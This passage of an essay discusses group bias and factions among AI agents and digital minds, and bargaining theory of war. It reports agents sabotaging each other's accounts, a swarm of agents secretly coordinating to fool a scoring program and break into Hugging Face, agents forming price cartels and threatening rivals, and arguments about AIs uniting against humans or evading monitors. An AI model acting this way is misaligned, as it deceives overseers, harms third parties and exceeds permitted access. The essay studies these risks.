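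Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity toward the other group but gave insiders less than one extra point, even after seeing each group favor itself. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. The result shows that a model trained on human text can resist a partisan norm, although Chen tested Opus in only eight societies per condition.

### Attacks, betrayals and offers to leave

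Chen also used invented logs to test how agents respond when their group is in trouble. In one log, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. An attack can make people defend their group harder, as in De Dreu's conflict game. The agents showed no consistent response. GPT-4o favored its own group by 2.4 points more than before, while GPT-5.1 favored it by 2.0 points less.

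Many of the agents under attack deserted when they could join a neutral third group. Leaving meant giving up 3 of their 10 points, yet every agent running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or Astra left, as did 30 to 72 percent of those on several other models. Some of these models had said they would stay. Deserting at a loss does not fit parochial altruism, which involves accepting losses for the sake of one's group.

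Betrayal by group members had a more uniform effect. If two members of the agent's own group targeted it while the others went along, the agent usually kept 8 or 9 of its 10 points afterward instead of giving them to outsiders. Apologizing and returning the stolen points both helped, but on 14 of 15 models a public reprimand from the rest of the group helped most. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal, GPT-5.6 Terra favored its group by 2.3 points if nobody had done anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the culprits returned the points, and 9.3 after a reprimand. Conformity would explain this, because a reprimand shows the agent what its group approves of.

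Another of the theory's predictions mostly failed. Chen predicted that if one member of a group won a tournament and shared the prize, agents would treat the whole group more generously. They did not, except perhaps on the two smallest models. She suggests that agents infer a norm only from repeated behavior, which is plausible, but she proposed this explanation after the result.

Agents rarely accepted a free offer to change groups, though on the weaker models an invitation from a richer group was often enough to make them leave. When the log showed that they had moved, agents on 14 of 15 models favored strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one. Someone deeply attached to a group would not be expected to switch so completely; people who emigrate usually keep some affection for their first country.

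### How a small bias could divide a population

Chen's agents had a group norm to copy from the start or developed one within a few rounds. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulate many more interactions, using 100 simple learners instead of language models. Each learner has yes-or-no opinions on a list of issues and a level of trust in every other learner. When one learner states an opinion, the listener moves toward that opinion if it trusts the speaker and away from it otherwise. The listener also trusts the speaker more if they agree and less if they disagree. If the stated opinion is a surprise, the listener mainly revises either its own opinion or its trust in the speaker, whichever it was less sure of.

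Each learner also has one of two meaningless labels. Let *h* be how strongly the listener agrees with a message, with disagreement as a negative number. A biased listener replaces it with

*h* + *b* if the speaker has the same label, and *h* − *b* if the speaker has the other label

Suppose *b* is 1. If an insider says something the listener mildly disagrees with (−0.5), the bias raises the score to +0.5 and the listener trusts the insider more. An outsider loses trust even for saying something the listener mildly agrees with, because the bias lowers the score from +0.5 to −0.5.

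Caticha and colleagues varied the strength of the bias and the share of learners that had it. They found four outcomes:

| Bias in the population | Whom learners trust | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Those who agree with them, whatever their label | Two opposing camps unrelated to the labels |
| Toward one's own label, and common | Their own label | Two opposing camps that match the labels |
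| Strong, but with many unbiased learners | Their own label | Two camps that mostly do not match the labels |
| Toward the other label, and common | The other label | No stable camps |

The first row matters most for digital minds. Learners with no group bias still split into two camps that distrusted each other, because small early agreements built trust and trust produced more agreement. Removing all favoritism from individual minds might therefore not prevent factions, but it would make it harder to predict who would join which one.

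The second and third rows show why testing minds one at a time can mislead. The outcome also depends on how many others share the bias, so a tester could measure *b* perfectly in one learner and still not know which outcome to expect. Caticha and colleagues draw a parallel with the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where OpenAI's agents coordinated in ways that no test of a single agent would have revealed.

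Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, showed that language-model agents can settle on shared conventions without anyone imposing them. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can strengthen the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn existing ones, depending on group size.

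But the four outcomes are less secure. Caticha and colleagues built the bias into the learners and used a language model only to check the basic rules for changing opinions and trust. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7 percent of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86 percent of 712. They did not give the model a group label or test many copies of it together, and they name experiments with populations of language agents as the next step.

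### Disposition or conformity

Lee thinks models absorbed group bias from human text and can show it whenever a group label is visible. Chen finds no evidence of a fixed disposition and thinks the agents are following their group's example. Developers need to change the models if Lee is right, but they may do more by controlling what agents see one another do if Chen is.

Chen's reversed histories are the best evidence on either side. An agent with a fixed preference for its own group should resist favoring the other one, but nearly every model switched easily. Her explanation also fits what happened when she gave familiar agents new names. When she hid the labels, agents still favored the insiders they had played with, because they recognized them as individuals and not out of a lasting loyalty. With new names, this favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of 15 models.

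However, conformity to behavior observed in the society cannot explain favoritism in the first round, when agents have no history to observe. In the costly version, the label alone produced about 2 points of first-round favoritism on most models and 4.4 on GPT-5.4. This might reflect a weak disposition, or an expectation from human writing about how teammates behave. Either way, a small initial bias can become the norm that the other agents copy. Astra's societies stayed fair because its agents began with an even split, not because they would have resisted an unfair norm.

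Both explanations can therefore be right, with text first giving the models a slight bias toward insiders and imitation then making it much larger. A simpler possibility is that the models continue whatever pattern they find in the log without representing it as a norm. The experiments with stingy insiders are some evidence against this, because the stronger models broke with the pattern between groups to reward a generous individual. But they may have been continuing another pattern, since rewarding generosity is very common in human writing.

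Like the agents, people follow norms for sharing, and some of their favoritism disappears when they cannot expect anything in return. But humans who grew up among fair neighbors might still have an innate readiness to turn on outsiders, while nothing in Chen's results suggests that the agents do.

### Role-play, wording and famous experiments

A review by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Chen, found that 90 percent of experiments on AI societies break at least one principle of valid design. Several of these problems affect the results on group bias.

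Wording can change the results. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. Replacing "group" with "team" raised the label effect in the free version to the maximum of 10 points on two models. The history effect persisted across all four wordings on nine stronger models, and Chen limits her main claim to those models.

Agents may also take sides because they are playing a role. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed personas, with ages, occupations and interests, and asked them factual questions. After an agent answered correctly, a peer with a similar persona and a peer with a very different one each gave it a different wrong answer. The agent switched to the similar peer's answer more often, and this bias grew as the difference between the two peers increased. When only the dissimilar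 peer was right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored it. Removing the persona descriptions nearly eliminated the bias, and telling agents to judge arguments on their merits reduced it. The agents may have trusted similar peers because their roles seemed to call for it, as an actor playing a farmer might trust another farmer. Even so, people who relied on such agents would still get wrong answers.

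*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that without a persona, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused to divide resources between groups 23.8 percent of the time in one version of the minimal-group task. With a persona, whether agreeable or disagreeable, it refused about 2 percent of the time. Discarding refusals can make the average bias look larger than it is, because the remaining answers come disproportionately from cases where the model was willing to discriminate.

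The models were also trained on text about Tajfel's experiments. Barrie and Törnberg have argued that researchers cannot distinguish behavior that emerges in an AI society from behavior that models learned from descriptions of the same experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, favoritism in an altered version of the task was roughly 60 percent as large as in the familiar one, which suggests that familiarity explains some of the effect but not all of it. Chen's reversed histories are a better answer to the objection, because a model reproducing Tajfel's result would favor its own group whatever the log showed. They show that the models' copying of the log is not just a repetition of Tajfel's result, but they don't rule this out for the bias that the label produces on its own.

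Finally, Lee tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and much larger models are now common. But greater capability does not reliably remove the bias. In Chen's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna showed some of the largest history effects, while the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, showed almost none because it divided points fairly evenly whatever it had seen. Chen's sample is also lopsided, since fifteen of its eighteen models came from one company.

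### What carries over to brain-inspired minds

These experiments suggest that a cortex-like learner could quickly pick up favoritism from partisan companions, since some of Chen's models did so in two rounds. Even if designers left out Byrnes's hostile rewards, they would still have to consider what the mind read and whom it worked with.

These results are very weak evidence about emulations. Language models have no hypothalamus or childhood, and Chen's agents kept no memory of their earlier choices. If an emulation turned against outsiders because of a circuit inherited from the human brain, a fair history might not reduce that bias as it did in GPT-5.6 Terra. Likewise, an AI agent deserting its group under attack is no evidence that an emulated soldier would do the same.

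Learners that have never seen human text are a better comparison for some brain-inspired designs. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that start with no knowledge and learn from raw images and rewards. They came to favor others of one color because they had more experience with that color and associated it with reward. Enough good experiences with the other color could overcome the bias, but the agents took longer to lose it than to acquire it. This supports the expectation that a cortex-like learner would prefer familiar partners, and it suggests that designers should mix groups early instead of correcting the preference later.

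There is even less evidence about hostility. Chen's agents could withhold points from outsiders but could not spend points to take theirs away, and Lee's agents could criticize outsiders but rarely did. None of these experiments used Halevy's game, which would be inexpensive to run on language-model agents and would show whether they only neglect outsiders or also choose to hurt them. Most of these experiments also used invented groups. Agents in the real world differ in who built them and whom they serve, and researchers have begun to ask whether agents trust their own model family more (*LLMs Trust Their Own*, 2026) or treat humans as outsiders (*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, 2026).

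## Where the lines between groups would fall

Chen and Lee told each agent which group it belonged to. Digital minds at work might have to decide this for themselves. The engineer whose copy works for a rival shipping company, for example, could side with that copy, his employer, other emulations, or digital minds in general.

If digital minds track alliances as people did in the basketball team experiment, a boundary will matter to them only when it is visible and minds on the same side have a reason to help each other.

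### Lineage

One copy of John could recognize another by asking about something only John remembers, such as what he whispered to his sister at their father's funeral. But a copy that a rival had stolen and edited could also answer, so a correct answer would show shared ancestry but not loyalty. Language models have no childhood to ask about, but they may know their own writing style. Liron Soffer and colleagues, in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that models judging text recognize and favor their own writing.

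Copies start with the same values, which is one reason Hanson expects clans of them to stick together. But their circumstances can still set them against each other. Two copies of John will cooperate if both want to cure their sister's illness, though they may not if they have opposite orders.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave three instances of the same model conflicting orders. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down each other's work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

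Anthropic ran this conflict 120 times with each model. Mythos 5, one of the newer models, reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either never settled or ended by force, usually when one agent locked the others out. Agents that made peace often apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. However, the most capable models often locked the other agents out first and negotiated afterward.

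The agents may not have known they were copies of one another. One hesitated to cut off the others' access because this could harm "real colleagues". A shared origin did not prevent the fight, but copies that recognized each other might have behaved differently.

Copies can also act together without meaning to. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time, 18 of them gave their version of a project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which left everybody worse off. Outsiders might therefore mistake a lineage for a faction when its members have only reasoned alike, for example if they all sold the same shares on the same morning.

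### The swarm

Agents can cooperate closely when they face the same problem instead of having opposite orders. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. Many had impossible tasks, so they worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues to how that program worked.

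METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes what the agents wrote about each other. OpenAI let investigators from METR, which tests AI systems, read the agents' private reasoning. The agents called the others "peers" and "the collective". One was amazed to find a "huge distributed agent swarm" and wondered which of its teams to join. Agents with the same task called each other "exact duplicates" and formed teams, so they grouped themselves at least partly by shared task.

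Some agents risked their own tasks for the others. The agents wanted to know whether they could replace an impossible target with an easier one, so volunteers tried to crash their own targets. A volunteer whose target did not come back would almost certainly fail. Recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to take part. One agent reasoned that it "should obey collective", then tried to delay the experiment by two hours, but decided to go ahead after another agent argued that the result would save hundreds. Another agreed to end its run early although it had a very large budget left.

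These sacrifices show less devotion than they seem to, because several of the volunteers thought they had already failed. They had seen their answers by cheating and expected the scoring program to disqualify them. The agent with the large budget decided that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". In fact, OpenAI was not checking how agents had found their answers, so the volunteers could have earned full marks by handing in what they had. They gave up more than they knew, but their motives depend on what they believed when they volunteered.

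The agents also had an ordinary reason to cooperate, since a general way to fool the scoring program would have helped all of them. METR had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the break-in. An agent could give several reasons, and METR did not check the labels closely. Ninety-seven agents wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, while only 21 mentioned helping peers, empowering the collective or returning favors. On these figures, the shared task explains most of the cooperation, although Soffer and colleagues write that the agents developed a shared group identity.

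Self-interest cannot explain all of the help agents gave each other, because some agents helped when they had nothing left to gain. They set up programs that would send information to the others after their own run had ended. METR saw very few explicit exchanges of favors and did not notice agents freeloading on other agents' work.

Training may account for some of this generosity. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI blames part of the behavior on training agents to work under another agent's direction, which taught them to defer to other agents. Some agents also reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so, much as Chen's agents copied whatever their group had done before. Deference differs from group loyalty because an agent that obeys any agent with a plan might obey an outsider just as readily.

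The agents showed only the altruistic half of parochial altruism. They helped their own side, and although they broke into Hugging Face, they did it to get information and had no apparent wish to hurt it. They all belonged to one company and ran on that company's models, so the incident can't show whether lineage, architecture or ownership mattered to them.

### Architecture

Minds with the same design could share interests even if they descended from different people. Emulations of John and Mary would both need software that can run a copied brain, so they might campaign together against a government ban on it. But they would also need the same kind of chips, and a shortage could turn them against each other while leaving minds on other hardware unaffected.

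Soffer and colleagues tested whether language models are influenced more by their own kind. They used 12 freely available models from three families, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and nine sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. The model then saw each of those questions again, along with scripted answers from seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched to that answer.

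Without any group labels, the models switched 13.3 percent of the time. Soffer and colleagues then told each model which group it belonged to and labeled the seven peers:

| Groups | Switched when the peers were from the model's own group | Switched when the peers were from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |
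| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |

Two of the differences from 13.3 percent were too small or too uneven across models to be statistically significant. The models were significantly less likely to follow a wrong majority of GPT models. They seemed more likely to follow their own family, but that result was unreliable, mainly because the smallest Llama model behaved differently from the rest.

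Humans show the same pattern. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, people accepted an obviously wrong answer 32 percent of the time when nobody mentioned groups, 58 percent when it came from their own group, and 8 percent when it came from another group. Sharing a group therefore raised agreement much more in people than in models. But the arbitrary labels cut the models' agreement with outsiders by about two-thirds, close to the three-quarters in the human experiment.

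Surprisingly, a color made the models discount outsiders more than a real difference in design did. One possible reason is that "Green" only marks a peer as an outsider, whereas "GPT" also suggests a capable system that may be worth listening to. Soffer and colleagues always used GPT as the other family, so their results don't show how a Llama model would treat a Gemma model.

Following a wrong answer is also different from favoring one group over another. The outsiders in this experiment were always wrong, so ignoring them made the models more accurate. A model might distrust an outsider's arithmetic and still divide money fairly with that outsider.

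The bias nearly disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering. Without labels, they switched only 6.7 percent of the time, and when the majority was unanimous, only the arbitrary labels still made a significant difference. All 12 models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, when the leading systems normally reason at length. The results are more relevant to the cheap models that companies run without reasoning.

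Labels are easy to fake, however. Models followed the seven peers' wrong answer 19.6 percent of the time when Soffer and colleagues described the peers as "safety-aligned", but only 6.2 percent of the time when the peers were described as not safety-aligned. The models had no way to check either description. Whoever writes the labels may therefore have considerable power over whom a mind trusts.

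### Owner

Owners are well placed to write those labels. A company could give all its digital minds a company name and a digital key that outsiders can't forge, and could limit whom they talk to. It could also tie their interests together by running more copies of every mind in a successful team. Most owners have reason to want minds that favor the company without hating its rivals, though some might prefer minds that do both.

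Unlike ancestry, ownership can change overnight. If one shipping company bought the other, the two competing engineers would become colleagues. A boundary based on ownership might therefore move more easily than one based on lineage, unless the minds remembered a long conflict with each other.

There is very little evidence about how strong this tie would be. None of the experiments discussed so far put copies of one model under rival owners and measured whom they helped. The closest is Anthropic's experiment with the conflict over the program, in which copies followed their separate orders and sabotaged one another. But an order is a much weaker tie than an owner, because these agents had no employer whose success they shared and no history of being rewarded for loyalty.

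Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that digital minds with rival owners might not act as rivals. Between three and eight agents competed to sell goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The dividing line was between sellers and customers, which might please the agents' owners but would be bad for anyone buying from them.

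A common owner does not guarantee loyalty to that owner either. OpenAI's agents all belonged to OpenAI, and they cooperated to fool its test.

Researchers could measure how strongly ownership affects loyalty with a fairly simple experiment. They could put copies of John and Mary to work at each of two rival companies, and let each John divide ten points between a John at the other company and a Mary at his own. A John who gave more to the other John would be putting lineage ahead of ownership. They could then repeat the test after the company had rewarded its whole team for several rounds, to see whether shared success shifted his loyalty. Researchers could already run this test on language-model agents, using two models in place of John and Mary.

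### Machines and humans

Humans and language-model agents are usually easy to tell apart, since humans type slowly and need to sleep. Digital minds might also have interests that set them apart from humans, such as avoiding shutdown or getting more electricity for data centers. But most would work for humans, and many would depend on a human owner to keep running.

Emulations blur this boundary. An emulation of John would remember having a body and might have a living wife and children. He could easily think of himself as human and side with his family against software that had never been a person, though his family might not still count him as human.

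The evidence about language models is mixed. Laurito and colleagues found in 2025 that models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. Soffer and colleagues found that models were significantly more likely to follow a wrong majority when it consisted of AI assistants, but did not significantly discount a human majority. By the test that Balliet and colleagues applied to people, this counts as favoritism toward AIs but not as a penalty for humans.

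Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing penalty. Developers train models to take human input seriously, which could cancel the usual distrust of outsiders. Or the models may have already treated the unlabeled participants as human, in which case labeling them human added no information.

Models that favor their own group can disregard a human even if they don't penalize outsiders. In another version of the experiment, one of the seven peers gave the right answer. When that peer came from the other group, the models followed their own group's wrong answer 21.4 percent of the time, averaged over the three kinds of group, compared with 16.7 percent when nobody disagreed. There was still an increase when the dissenter was a human among AI assistants, though it was the smallest of the three. If several AI reviewers approve a faulty piece of software and a human engineer objects,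 an AI deciding between them might trust the reviewers more because of her objection.

A different experiment found no favoritism toward AIs when humans were involved. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Zongwei Wang and colleagues adapted Tajfel's allocation task for 64 agents in two groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns, and any gain for one meant a loss for the other. Three versions of the task varied how many points an outsider lost for each point an insider gained. When both groups consisted of agents, they favored insiders in all three versions. When they learned that the other group was entirely human, they showed no bias and chose columns near the middle, as they did when both recipients came from the same group.

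Wang and colleagues think that models learned from human text to favor insiders, and that a separate norm of treating humans well overrides this bias when a model recognizes that it is dealing with a human. If they are right, humans are protected by a norm that developers taught these models and could fail to teach later ones. The norm would not protect a digital mind from another lineage. It is unclear whether it would protect an emulation, which might insist that it was human but seem to other minds to be just another program.

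The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why AIs received special treatment in only one of them. A model can find other AIs more believable and still think that humans deserve an equal share. Neither experiment gave the models anything to lose, so it is hard to know how they would treat humans who threatened to shut them down.

### Would AIs unite against humans?

Hanson doubts that AIs would naturally form a single coalition, though people who worry about an AI takeover often imagine the AIs on one side and humans on the other. He considers their fear itself partly an in-group bias, because they see future AIs as more threatening than future humans mainly for being different from us.

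Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, defends this second point with an analogy. Smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they never join forces because they don't usually see themselves as a group with common interests. AIs might be just as divided. A program that manages a hospital could have more in common with the hospital's doctors than with a program that trades oil. If war broke out, humans and AIs could be on both sides.

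Barnett also argues that violent plots are hard to organize because the plotters have to tell others what they intend, and anyone they tell may disagree and expose them. An AI whose job was to catch deceptive AIs would have no strong reason to join a plot just because the plotters were also AIs.

Critics reply that rivals can combine against a weaker party without liking each other. European states often fought one another, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves. A people that relied on those rivalries for protection would have been badly mistaken. AIs could likewise compete fiercely with each other and still agree to act against humans.

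AIs might find it easier to deal with each other than with humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares the situation to three suspects questioned separately by police. Two of them know each other well enough to guess what alibi the other will invent. Their stories match, so the third suspect's story looks like a lie, although nobody meant to harm him. AIs that think alike could cooperate in the same way and leave humans worse off. The essay adds that superintelligent AIs could probably work out how to state their own values precisely. If they could also prove those statements to each other, they could make bargains that no human could join on equal terms.

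The owners of rival AIs would have little reason to let each other's systems inspect their code, but each owner could examine its own system closely. Humans also have courts and contracts, which may let them make more reliable promises to an AI than a conspiring AI could. An AI that wanted more computing time might do better to earn it under a contract than to trust other AIs to share it after a war.

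Much of this dispute depends on how alike the AIs would be. Suppose each recruit to a plot has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If 100 recruits decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But if all 100 are copies that reason identically, either all report it or none do, so the chance is 1 percent. Barnett's argument about plots is therefore strong for a varied population of AIs but weak for a single lineage.

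The agents in OpenAI's test were closer to a single lineage. At least one refused to join the break-in because the plan was malicious, but Anderson wrote in August 2026 that there was no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. He also pointed out that the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they were not a fair sample of OpenAI's agents.

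Anderson wants companies to monitor their agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. Such a monitor would be less likely to fail at the same time as the agents it watches. It might also be harder for the agents to persuade, since the models that Soffer and colleagues tested followed a wrong majority about half as often when it was labeled as coming from another family as when it was unlabeled.

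## What factions would mean for peace

Digital minds could divide along any of these lines and still live in peace. Rival companies and football clubs mostly do, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. If the Johns and the Marys fought over a data center, the winner would get a damaged one. Whether factions would endanger peace therefore depends largely on what could stop them from making a deal.

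### Why rivals fight when a deal would leave both better off

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked this question about states. Suppose the Johns and the Marys dispute 100 units of computing power. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. Each side can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units from war. Both would do better with any split that gives each side more than 40, so the Johns could get anything between 40 and 60. This range is 20 units wide, the total the two sides would lose by fighting.

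The same is true if one side is stronger. If the Johns had a 70 percent chance of winning, war would be worth 60 units to them and 20 to the Marys, and both would prefer any split that gave the Johns between 60 and 80. The Johns would get more, but the range would still be 20 units wide. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars came to see war as a failure of bargaining instead of simply a pursuit of victory.

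Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational opponents might fail to agree. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by lying about them. If the Johns and the Marys each believe they have a 60 percent chance of winning, war seems worth 50 units to each, and no split can give both more than that. Talking may not help, because a weak side would also claim to be strong.

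The other reason is that nobody can make them keep their promises. Suppose that next month the Johns will open a data center that raises their chance of winning a war to 80 percent. War will then be worth 70 units to the Johns and 10 to the Marys, so the Marys can't expect more than 30 from any deal. They can expect 40 if they attack today. The Johns would promise them 45 to prevent an attack, but next month the Johns would have no reason to keep that promise. The Marys may therefore attack even though neither side has misjudged the other or hates it.

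Some prizes, such as a throne, also seem impossible to divide. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because rivals can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that wars over indivisible prizes are really due to commitment problems. Two princes could agree to toss a coin for a throne, but the loser would still have an army, so neither could be sure that the other would accept the result.

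### What hostility adds

Fearon's conclusion assumes that neither side enjoys the fight itself. Out-group hostility undermines that assumption because a hostile side sees the other's losses as gains.

Suppose each side subtracts *s* times the other's payoff from its own. If the Johns get *x* units in a deal, they value it at *x* − *s*(100 − *x*). War gives both sides 40, so they value war at 40 − 40*s*. They prefer the deal if

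*x* − *s*(100 − *x*) > 40 − 40*s*

Collecting the terms gives *x*(1 + *s*) > 40 + 60*s*, so the Johns must get more than (40 + 60*s*) / (1 + *s*) units. The Marys need the same minimum. The width of the range is what remains of the 100 units after subtracting both minimums:

100 − 2(40 + 60*s*) / (1 + *s*) = 20(1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*)

The last column of this table gives the chance of winning that both sides would have to believe they had for the range to disappear:

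| Hostility (*s*) | Minimum for each side | Width of the range | Believed chance of winning that rules out a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 44 | 12 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 6.7 | 53.3% |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured *s* in a digital mind. But it suggests that moderate hostility could be dangerous without causing a war by itself. At an *s* of 0.5, an even split is still better than war, but a little overconfidence on both sides is enough to rule out that split. At an *s* of 1, each side cares only about its lead over the other, as some of Tajfel's boys seemed to. A war that harms both sides equally doesn't reduce either side's lead, so neither has a reason to avoid it.

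If only the Johns are hostile, a deal is always possible in this example, because the Marys will accept anything above 40 units and even extremely hostile Johns will settle for just under 60. However, the Johns get better terms, because at an *s* of 0.5 they will refuse anything below 46.7, whereas without hostility they might have settled for 40. Their owner might therefore want them to stay hostile.

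In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton examine this danger for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AIs. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. It might want to harm everyone, take revenge on those who wronged it, or harm members of a particular group. Only the last is out-group hostility by definition, but revenge could easily become hostility to a group if the agent blamed every member for what one did.

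Macé and colleagues suggest several ways training could accidentally produce spite. Rivals may give in to an agent that is willing to fight even when fighting would ruin it, so spite can increase its reward. If developers keep only the highest scorer, an agent can survive by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own. An agent that imitates people may copy their vengefulness. Training can also leave excessive punishments uncorrected. If a threat of endless retaliation stops everyone from cheating, the agent never has to carry it out, so training doesn't teach it to be more lenient.

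These arguments don't come from experiments. The closest evidence is from Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals after Anthropic had trained it in business and in resisting hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left out this training. An agent that forms a cartel with its rivals probably doesn't want them to suffer, so this looks more like ruthlessness than spite. But the result suggests that training an agent to defend itself can also make it more aggressive.

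### How copying and speed change the odds

Digital minds could prove their strength in ways that human armies can't. A faction could let a rival's inspectors read its code or watch its copies fight a simulated battle. If both sides then agreed on who would win a war, they could settle without fighting one.

Goldstein (2025) is less hopeful in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He applies Fearon's model to conflict between humans and AIs with roughly human abilities, and expects them to disagree about their chances of winning more than human enemies do. Even developers have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals, so being able to read its code may not help much. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does little to predict how well it would fight, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Two lineages with similar designs might judge each other better,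 because each could learn about its rival by studying itself.

Being honest about an advantage can also destroy it. If the Johns proved they could win by revealing a flaw in the Marys' security, the Marys would fix the flaw. Copying also makes armies harder to count. An inspector who finds a thousand Johns on Monday could face a hundred thousand by Friday if they have rented enough servers. Monitoring the computers would probably be easier than monitoring the minds.

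Spying could remove uncertainty without the other side's consent. If the Johns stole a copy of the Marys' chief negotiator, they could rehearse the talks with her a thousand times and learn the least she would accept. That would make it easier for the Johns to avoid starting a war by accident, but the Marys would get a poor deal.

Readable code could also make promises more believable. A faction could edit its copies so that they would never attack first, then let its rivals check the change. No human government can do this with its soldiers. The rivals would still need to know that the code they inspected was the code being run, and that nobody would change it back.

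However, software can become more powerful very quickly, which makes promises about the future harder to trust. Goldstein expects more data and computing power to improve AIs, sometimes suddenly, and expects AIs to help build better AIs. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can bargain through gradual shifts in power, which makes sudden shifts more dangerous. A dispute over whether a faction may improve itself would be particularly hard to settle, because any concession would make that faction stronger in the next dispute.

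Speed could make peace easier or harder to keep. Minds that ran a thousand times faster than humans could fit almost three years of negotiations into one day. But Goldstein points out that people make more errors when they decide quickly, and that a rapid shift in power leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach a settlement. If only one side were fast, it might finish an attack before the other could organize a response.

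The willingness to lose copies affects peace more directly, by narrowing the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. That range is as wide as the total the two sides would lose by fighting. If backups reduced each side's loss from 10 units to 2, war would be worth 48 units to each, and the range would shrink from 20 units to 4. Shulman's superorganisms, which could accept the loss of 90 percent of their members, would have little reason to compromise.

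A lineage with backups would still lose servers and customers in a war. Backups could also make peace more stable, because a lineage that could restart elsewhere after a defeat would have less to fear from a surprise attack, and so less reason to strike first. This would work only if its rivals couldn't find and destroy the backups.

If a war did start, agreed limits might keep it small. Goldstein, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, says that such limits depend on obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river, a border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. They work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AIs might have no civilians or cities that humans could offer to spare in return for the safety of their own. But two AI lineages would both have backups to protect, and a rule against destroying backups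 would be easy to understand, though perhaps hard to enforce.

### Where humans would stand

Humans could start such a war as well as be its targets. Goldstein expects people to see AIs as an out-group, and political leaders might blame AIs for lost jobs to distract from other problems. He compares humans and AIs to two ethnic groups in one country, where a powerful group's treatment of a weaker one can lead to civil war. In that case, human parochialism could be as dangerous as anything the AIs had inherited or learned.

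Humans could also be allies. A losing lineage might offer them good terms in exchange for electricity or legal protection, and human support could decide the outcome. Whether divisions among AIs would protect humans is disputed, but hostility between AIs could certainly hurt humans even when it was not aimed at them. Macé and colleagues point out that spite could keep AIs that share human values from joining forces against those that do not.

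Humans who own digital soldiers might go to war too easily, because they could lose 10,000 copies without facing any grieving families. Fearon deliberately leaves out wars in which leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he considers such wars very important. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two reasons to states competing over advanced AI. It finds a significant risk that one state will attack to stop another from getting ahead, mainly because neither can make a believable promise. In such a war, digital minds could be the prize or the weapons whether or not they felt loyal to a side.

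A conflict between lineages could hurt people who have no stake in it. Goldstein notes that data centers may be in cities, so an attack on one could kill many civilians. A lineage that cut off its rival's electricity might also cut off a hospital's.

### Peace through rights and trade

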